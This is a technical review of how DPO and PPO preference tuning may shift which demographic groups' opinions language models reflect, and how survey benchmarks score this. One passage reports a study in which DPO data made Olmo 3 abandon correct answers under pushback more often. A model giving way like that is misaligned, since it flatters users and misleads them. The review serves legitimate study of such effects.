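# Whose opinions language models reflect after DPO and after PPO

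## Two ways of training a model on human preferences

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is fluent but does not consistently answer questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This includes preference tuning, in which people or other AI models compare answers and developers make the model more likely to give the kind of answer these judges preferred.

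Many of those comparisons depend on tone, format or helpfulness, but some depend on politics, religion or morals, where judges disagree because the public does. After such training, a model's answers to survey questions may be closer to those of Democrats than Republicans, or to those of people in one country than another. Researchers measure this mostly by giving the model public opinion surveys and comparing its answers with those of demographic groups, as the benchmark OpinionQA does.

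The two best-known methods of preference tuning are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both can start from the same judges' comparisons, but they use them differently enough that the judges' influence on the model could depend on the method.

### From a judge's choice to a score

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models at various points in training, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Suppose a model writes two answers, one arguing for continued immigration and the other for a halt, and an annotator picks the first. The prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ form a preference pair.

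Before anyone uses the pair, the model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. Preference tuning adds a way to mark one answer as worse than another, which SFT lacks. Developers normally keep a frozen copy of the model after SFT as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far later training moves the model from it.

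To get from choices to something a computer can optimise, PPO and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the pro-immigration answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a judge picks the first is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The formula has no term for who the judge is, so a pool of annotators who split 73 to 27 along party lines produces the same gap as a pool of identical people who each pick the first answer 73% of the time.

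### The pair under PPO

In PPO, developers first use the pair to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its output replaced by a single number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, so our annotator's choice pushes the score of the first immigration answer up relative to the second. The language model itself never trains on the pair.

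What the language model trains on is its own writing. It samples new answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

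The first term is the average reward, with prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ sampled from the current model. In the second term, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is also averaged over prompts, and it is zero when the model answers as the reference model does. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point even when moving away would raise the reward.

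PPO proper is the algorithm that climbs towards this goal in small steps. At each step it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the sampled answers. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the model now, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the answer turned out than a further network, the value model, had predicted at that token. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more likely, the current batch of answers offers no further gain from raising it. This keeps any single batch from throwing the model off course.

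Suppose that during training the language model answers the immigration question in a third way, by setting out both sides and declining to choose. No annotator compared that answer with any other, so the reward model scores it by generalising from the pairs it was trained on. Training on these scores passes any slant in that generalisation on to the language model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

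### The pair under DPO

DPO skips both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the language model directly on the pair, with this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_c) - \beta \log q(y_r)\big)\big], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $q(y)$ is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. The formula is Bradley-Terry again, with $\beta \log q(y)$ in place of the score. This term is the answer's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the answer has become relative to the reference model, and $\beta$ has the same role as before. The substitution is derived from PPO's objective, and under ideal conditions the two methods have the same optimum.

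For the immigration pair, the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.693, because the model and the reference model are identical and both ratios are 1. Suppose training doubles the probability of the pro-immigration answer and halves that of the other answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, or 0.139, and the loss drops to about 0.626. Each update gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly than to pairs it already ranks correctly.

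The loss is the same 0.626 if the chosen answer's probability halves while the rejected answer's falls to an eighth, because it depends only on how much one probability changes relative to the other. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that the lost probability may go to answers that aren't in the data. On a political question, a model could therefore learn to prefer "continue immigration" to "halt it" and still shift mostly towards some other response that no judge endorsed.

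Simple preference optimization (SimPO) is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and requires the chosen answer to score higher by a fixed margin $\gamma$. Its loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma\big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\big)$, where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens.

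### Two differences under one name

Methods that learn from answers the model samples during training are online methods. Offline methods learn from a dataset that someone fixed beforehand.

| Method | Answers it learns from | Source of the signal | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | fresh samples (online) | separate reward model | yes |
| GRPO | fresh samples (online) | reward model or checking program | usually |
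| DPO | fixed pairs (offline) | label on each pair | yes |
| SimPO | fixed pairs (offline) | label on each pair | no |

Switching from PPO to DPO therefore changes both whether there is a separate reward model and whether the model trains on freshly sampled answers. If a PPO model ended up closer to one party's views than its DPO counterpart, the cause might be how the reward model scored answers nobody had judged, or that the model trained on its own output. The comparison alone cannot distinguish these causes. Hybrids could help, since they vary one feature at a time. Online DPO, for instance, applies the DPO loss to pairs of answers that the current model has just written and that a judge labels during training.

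The two methods also differ in how they penalize a model for straying from the reference model. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), PPO applies the penalty explicitly throughout training, whereas DPO's loss guarantees the constraint only at its optimum. Raheja and Pochhi see this as one reason DPO overfits its data more easily. The difference is best read as a consequence of DPO working offline, because measuring the penalty properly requires samples from the current model.

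### Where opinions get in

A model can acquire opinions before DPO or PPO begins, starting with its pretraining text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of openly documented models and found a left-leaning skew in every dataset. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models, both in most base models and after post-training. This correlation does not prove that the text caused the stances, but it does mean that models usually have political leanings before preference tuning begins.

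Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model separately on two popular supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets and tracked its answers on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a position on immigration.

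The judges that supply preferences are now often language models rather than people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In about half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. For nearly all the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from those of 23 open models. Training on these pairs made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer under pushback (32% of the time, up from 12%), although the data contained no overt examples of this behavior. Abandoning a correct answer is different from holding a political opinion, but the result makes it plausible that preference data could pass on opinions without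 any single pair looking suspicious.

The reward model, if there is one, can add its own slant through generalisation, and the algorithm is the last influence. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO-like algorithms generally matters far less than the initial model and the data. He is writing about performance, and opinions may behave differently, but his view is a reason to expect that the other influences could easily mask any effect of the algorithm.

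### What a clean test needs

A test of whether PPO and DPO lead to different opinions therefore has to hold constant the earlier stages at which opinions can enter the model. Both runs must start from the same model, with the same pretraining and SFT. They must also use the same preference data, so PPO's reward model must be trained on exactly the pairs that DPO uses. The experimenters must score the results for each group separately, because they cannot tell from an overall shift towards "support" on immigration whether the model moved closer to young people, graduates or Democrats. Two models with the same average stance can also resemble different groups on individual questions.

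No published study appears to meet all three requirements for PPO and DPO. Bhatia and colleagues come close by comparing PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference data, but they score stances on topics and do not match them to demographic groups. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores agreement with pairs of opposing groups, using controlled mixtures of the groups' opinions as training data, but its online method is GRPO, not PPO.

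### How developers combine the methods

In practice, developers seldom choose only one of the two methods. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which made PPO famous, used SFT, then a reward model, then PPO. By late 2024 the standard open recipe had become SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance whether a sum comes to 77 or code passes its tests, and the model earns reward only if it is. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows this order. Its developers, in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, defend DPO as stable, easy to iterate on and needing little compute.

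No program can check an answer to the immigration question, so RLVR does not reward a stance directly. It also does not necessarily remove a stance the model learned earlier. In the Olmo 3 model that Blank and colleagues studied, the tendency to give in appeared at the DPO stage and stayed about the same through RLVR.

These mixed recipes mean that labelling a model simply "DPO" or "PPO" can be misleading. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes using DPO to tune OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on preferences, and then PPO for the RLVR stage, with GRPO replacing PPO in the 32-billion-parameter version. Sorting released models by whether their documentation mentions PPO would put the smaller OLMo 2 models in the PPO group, although PPO optimised checkable answers and DPO handled the preferences. Meta used DPO for Llama 3's preference stage, but a DPO label would miss the role of the reward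 model that filtered the answers used in each round of SFT.

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, until then a researcher at the Allen Institute, observes that most of the leading open-weight recipes of 2026 have dropped DPO and now use preferences as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Several also train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merge their skills into one final model.

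That reinforcement learning stage often uses GRPO, which *WildTrace* (2026) counts among the widely used techniques for training language models. Evidence on GRPO therefore matters alongside evidence on PPO, because GRPO is closer to current practice and also relies on fresh samples. But it is an imperfect stand-in for PPO. When the reward in a GRPO experiment comes from a fixed rule, a comparison with DPO gives some evidence about fresh sampling but none about how a learned reward model scores opinions absent from its training data.

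## How survey benchmarks score whose opinions a model reflects

To find out whether PPO and DPO shift a model towards different groups' opinions, researchers need to measure how closely its answers match each group's. Most use OpinionQA, which covers groups within the United States, or GlobalOpinionQA, which compares countries. Both take their questions and human answers from polls that survey organisations had already run with thousands of people.

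### From a poll to an opinion distribution

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which is built from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 Americans whom the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. OpinionQA's 1,498 multiple-choice questions cover subjects from abortion to automation. Pew also records respondents' party, age, religion, income and other attributes, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 demographic groups answered. They weighted the responses to correct for who took part. If 40% of Democrats chose "a great deal" after weighting, that option has a probability of 0.40 in the Democrats' opinion distribution.

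Researchers give the model the survey question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letter probabilities to add up to 1. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, dividing each by their total of 0.60 gives a distribution of 50, 25, 17 and 8%. If a question has an option to refuse, Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of this calculation and compare refusal rates separately. In the basic test, the prompt mentions no group, so the result is the model's default distribution.

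*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) follows the same plan for countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of people's beliefs. Each country's distribution is the share of its respondents who chose each option. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this averages away disagreement within a country.

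Most countries have no data for most of the questions. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a processed version with 2,088 questions, 131 countries and 28,763 country-question pairs, or about 14 countries per question. Two countries' scores can therefore rest on largely different questions, and some of the gap between them may come from the questions rather than the model.

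### Two measures of distance

Most survey answers have an order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all", and OpinionQA's score makes use of it. Santurkar and colleagues number the options from 1 to $N$ and calculate the 1-Wasserstein distance $W$ between the model's distribution and the group's. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one option counts as 1. The representativeness score of model $m$ for group $G$ is

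$$R_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\, D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the two distributions for question $q$. Since $N-1$ is the largest distance possible, the score runs from 0 to 1. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", it gets the average of the other options' numbers.

No model can score 1 with every group, because the groups disagree. A model's scores with different groups are often close. OpenAI's early base model ada, for example, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. When the gaps are this small, a modest measurement flaw can change which group has the highest score.

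For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, again averaged over questions. For a model's distribution $P$ and a country's distribution $C$, with $M = (P+C)/2$ as the midpoint between them, the distance is

$$\text{JSD}(P,C) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(C\,\|\,M)}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same divergence that appears in PPO's penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the distance lies between 0 and 1.

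This measure ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale. A model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0, and so does one that always picks "not at all". Their Wasserstein scores would be 0.67 and 0. But the Jensen-Shannon version also works for questions whose options have no natural order. The choice doesn't always matter. Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their comparison of several prediction methods with a Wasserstein-type distance.

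### What sharpening does to the scores

Preference tuning often makes a model more certain of its answers, concentrating probability on one option. The effect of this sharpening on the scores is easiest to see in an invented example. On a question with four ordered options, 40% of group A choose option 1, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. Group B answers in exactly the reverse proportions. Three models answer the question:

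| Model | Wasserstein score with A | Wasserstein score with B | Jensen-Shannon score with A | Jensen-Shannon score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A's distribution | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Always picks option 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gives each option 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the model that always picks option 1, matching A means moving 30% of the probability by one step, 20% by two and 10% by three. The total is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, a third of the maximum of 3, so the score is 0.67. For B, the total is twice as large, 2.0, so the score is 0.33.

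The first two models both favour group A's most popular answer. On the Wasserstein measure, sharpening alone lowered both groups' scores by a third of the scale, while A's lead over B stayed at 0.33. Someone who looked only at A's score would conclude that the model had moved away from group A's opinions, when it had only put more probability on A's most popular answer. The model that answers at random even scores higher than the sharpened model with both groups.

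So if PPO and DPO sharpen a model by different amounts, a difference in absolute scores doesn't show that they favour different groups. It is better to check separately which group scores highest and by how much. But sharpening can change the ranking too. For example, a group C might lean the same way as A but be more united, with answers of 70, 20, 10 and 0%. The model that copies A scores 1.00 with A and 0.80 with C, while the model that always picks option 1 scores 0.67 with A and 0.87 with C. C ranks above A for the second model, even though both models favour the same answer. On the Jensen-Shannon measure, sharpening also shrinks A's lead over B from 0.39 to 0.24. A careful comparison would therefore also report how concentrated each model's answers are.

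Real models do concentrate their probability this sharply. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model, tuned with reinforcement learning, whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer. Training methods also seem to differ in how much they sharpen a model's answers. Liu and colleagues found that DPO made models highly confident whatever mixture of opinions they had trained on. They warn that scoring full distributions instead of only the most probable answer may change their ranking of training methods.

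### Majority answers and free text

Liu and colleagues' main measure, the agreement score, depends only on whether the model's most probable option matches the majority answer of one group or the other, so it avoids the problem of sharpening. The first two models in the table would get identical results, since option 1 is the most probable for both.

This method ignores the size of the disagreement. A yes-or-no question on which the two parties split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 counts as much as one on which they split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. Liu and colleagues note that the two parties' distributions are similar on many of their questions. Because they needed majority answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, they could also use only 200 of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

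The score also excludes any answer that matches neither majority. Such answers made up between 8 and 19% of the total on questions unlike those in the training data. Counting them would lower one Llama model's average agreement with Democrats on these questions from 50.5 to 42.0%, but would not change Liu and colleagues' conclusions about amplification.

A third approach is to let the model write freely and then label its answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, as Bhatia and colleagues do. This can record an answer that sets out both sides, which polls often don't offer as an option. But pollsters haven't collected essays from 60 demographic groups, so there is no matching human data to score the model's answers against.

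Free text also needs a labeller, usually another language model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 200 answers from two models and found 99% and 100% accuracy. The test was fairly easy, though, because the prompts had told the models to take a clear stance and 79% of the answers were plain disagreement.

### Option order and wording

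Any score based on multiple-choice questions assumes the model responds to what the options mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks for facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. All the models showed a substantial bias towards or against whichever answer was labelled A, and most of the smaller ones strongly favoured it.

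To cancel out the effect of option order, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings. Base models then gave almost the same probability to every option, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the US population's answers. GPT-4 came nearest to the population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

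This suggests that a model might seem to represent one group better than another simply because its answers are close to even. Such a model will score best with the group whose own answers are closest to even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. For instance, Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models came closest to people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic, and these groups have the most even answers within their categories.

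Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the order of the options. That doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, because reordering the options doesn't change how evenly each group's answers are spread. A better reason for caution is that the explanation fits some large tuned models less well. Before the averaging, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the pattern on the OpinionQA surveys.

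Option order caused a more serious problem for Liu and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of two groups' majority answers. Normally, a model agreed with a group more when that group's answers made up a larger share of the mixture. When the researchers reversed the order of the options at test time, this trend reversed too in most cases. For example, more training on Democrats' answers could make a model appear more Republican. Apparently the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers, which stood for strong or weak agreement in the original order.

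They also tried replacing the numbers with letters. This narrowed the gap in agreement scores between the extreme training mixtures by 0.04 to 0.19 in models trained only with SFT, but by 0.31 to 0.60 in three of the setups that went on to DPO or GRPO. A change of format can therefore affect some training methods more than others, which can look like a difference in the opinions they teach. Milder changes, such as asking which statement was closer to the model's own view, altered the gap by at most 0.15.

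Models without this unusual training also have this problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same questions to ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo. On average, a model's answer with the options reversed differed from its answer under another prompt format 47 to 51% of the time.

A model's score also depends on how the question is worded. Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Asking a Mistral model how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its score from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis, where lower means further left. Across ten such rewordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. The rewordings shifted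 the models by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

### Forced choices and refusals

Röttger and colleagues then dropped the four options and asked the same two models for texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces, still telling them to take a side. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

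This one-sided pattern suggests that the format makes models more likely to agree or disagree, whatever the statement. But the result looks like a change of ideology, because about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changed answers that count on the economic axis, and 70% of Mistral's, moved from left to right.

Some researchers still consider fixed-choice tests useful. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass Test by citing work by David Rozado, who found that models' political bias keeps the same direction across many questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes an open dispute in which Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, while Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment once they removed the fixed choices.

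These findings are compatible, since a model can stay on the left in every format while its exact position moves a good deal. The results are therefore enough to say that a model leans left, but not to say whether a PPO or a DPO model leans further when both lean the same way.

Refusals complicate such a comparison because models refuse at very different rates. When Röttger and colleagues showed the four options without insisting on a choice, a Mistral model picked one for 76% of the statements. Zephyr, which its developers made from a Mistral model with DPO, never picked one. The Llama 2 Chat models, which Meta tuned with methods including PPO, picked one for 6.5 to 45% of the statements. These models differ in far more than their algorithm, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects of DPO and PPO. They do show that forcing a choice changes some models' responses much more than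 others'.

Pressing models to choose an answer also had uneven effects. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The GPT-4 models hardly ever chose an answer, however strong the prompt. If researchers score only valid answers, they may end up comparing two models on different sets of questions.

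Few of the invalid answers were flat refusals. In a sample of 100, Röttger and colleagues found that 95% stressed that the model could not hold opinions, but 63% also argued both sides and 22% argued for one side. Only 6% gave no answer.

OpinionQA doesn't have to discard such answers because it never lets the model write them. Suppose a model would begin with "As an AI" 99% of the time and with one of the answer letters the other 1%. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to total 100% still produces a complete opinion distribution, which looks no different from that of a model that answers readily. If a model declines at different rates after DPO and after PPO, the benchmark may be comparing an answer users often see with one they almost never see.

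### Reading probabilities or asking for percentages

Another option is to ask the model for the percentages outright. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first tried this with a biased coin. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the odds it had been told. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the odds directly.

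They then asked models to predict how particular groups would answer questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about books. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares, so 0 is perfect. These were the results for GPT-4:

| Way of obtaining the distribution | Average error |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
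| Equal shares for every option, with no model involved | 0.363 |
| Run of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Token probabilities, flattened by temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| Percentages stated in text | 0.229 |

By the standard method, GPT-4 did worse than a guess that ignores the question. Much of its error comes from putting too much probability on too few answers, since flattening the same probabilities halves the error. Flattening helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 much less, reducing its error only from 0.495 to 0.469, while asking for percentages reduced it to 0.244.

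Meister and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a group's opinions, not whether it expresses them, so their results don't imply that studies of PPO and DPO should ask for percentages. A model might correctly report that 40% of Republicans hold some view and never express that view itself. Liu and colleagues preferred option probabilities for a similar reason, arguing that percentages stated in text may not reflect the model's own preferences.

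Option probabilities may not match the answers users read. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model then wrote. The mismatch was larger for models that were worse at following instructions. The written answers also changed less than the first-token choices when the researchers reordered the options.

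A compromise is to have the model write its answer many times and count the results. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, did this with 143 World Values Survey questions and compared it with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from US respondents was 0.022 with repeated sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. On the same measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. So how answers are collected can change the score by more than the gap between two very different societies. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers and letting the model reason first, which is also closer to how people use chatbots.

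### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If sharpness accounts for much of the error, it might be possible to correct for it. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression that adjusts each share in a model's predicted distribution to bring it closer to the human figure. If a model tends to predict 60% where the true figure is nearer 40%, the regression lowers the prediction. They tested this on questions left out of the fitting. Across 15 models and three surveys, it improved the alignment score in 95% of settings, by 16.3% on average.

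The correction also narrowed the differences between models, which is more interesting for a comparison of methods. On OpinionQA questions asked in several paraphrases, with no group named, five leading models scored from 70.5 to 79.5% before the correction and from 88.8 to 89.9% after it. The ranking of the three ways of collecting answers changed too. Stated percentages had been the best, averaging 83.5%, but were the worst after the correction, at 86.7%.

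This supports the suspicion that large gaps in absolute scores often have little to do with which opinions a model favours. But a correction fitted to human data can erase real differences. Pulling every prediction towards an even split would raise many scores, as the random model in the worked example shows. Kambhatla and colleagues report that their correction helped some demographic groups and hurt others, so it can also affect how groups rank. It would be safer to give results both with and without the correction.

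### Matching averages without matching people

All the survey scores above treat each question separately, but in a real population, answers to different questions are correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in public life may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. A model could match the percentages on both questions and still fail to reproduce this correlation.

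In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like a group. They either named the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions.

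For most groups, the fine-tuned versions came closer to the human percentages. The researchers then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups, for people and for the models, and correlated the two sets of results. A perfect match would give 1, and two random halves of the human data gave 0.999. The fine-tuned versions scored only 0.090, while naming the group in the prompt scored 0.158 despite its worse percentages.

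Libovický found a similar mismatch by treating each run of the questionnaire as one respondent. With sampling and reasoning, the Mistral model gave average answers closer to the US public's than any other setup did. But the pattern of correlations between its answers was 1.62 away from Americans', while the populations of different countries are only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

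Neither study compared PPO with DPO, but sharpening is a problem here too. If tuning makes a model answer a question the same way on every run, the answer doesn't vary, so its correlation with answers to other questions is undefined.

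## What theory predicts when groups disagree

Much of the sharpening that complicates survey scores follows from the objective that PPO and DPO share. The same mathematics predicts which answer a model will sharpen towards. This is usually the answer most annotators chose, but sometimes the one the model already favoured before preference training.

### Why PPO and DPO have the same optimum

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the model can learn any distribution over answers and that training continues until it stops improving. PPO's objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Collecting both terms under one average gives

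$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers, which makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Training cannot change $Z$, so the best it can do is reduce the divergence to zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal PPO model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

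DPO begins with this result and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between two answers' scores, so $\log Z$ cancels, which leaves DPO's loss.

Training a reward model and training with DPO thus fit the same formula to the same votes. If both find the best fit, the reward model's scores and DPO's implicit rewards differ at most by a constant for each prompt. That constant has no effect on $\pi^*$, so the two tuned models are then identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the methods as two views of one problem.

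### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum looks like when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A, which supports immigration, and 40% prefer answer B, which opposes it. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes when the gap between the two scores is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. Putting that gap into $\pi^*$ gives

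$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In general, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$, where $p(y)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$. The table shows the final probability of answer A for several starting points and values of $\beta$.

| Reference model's probability for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
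|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% | over 99.99% |

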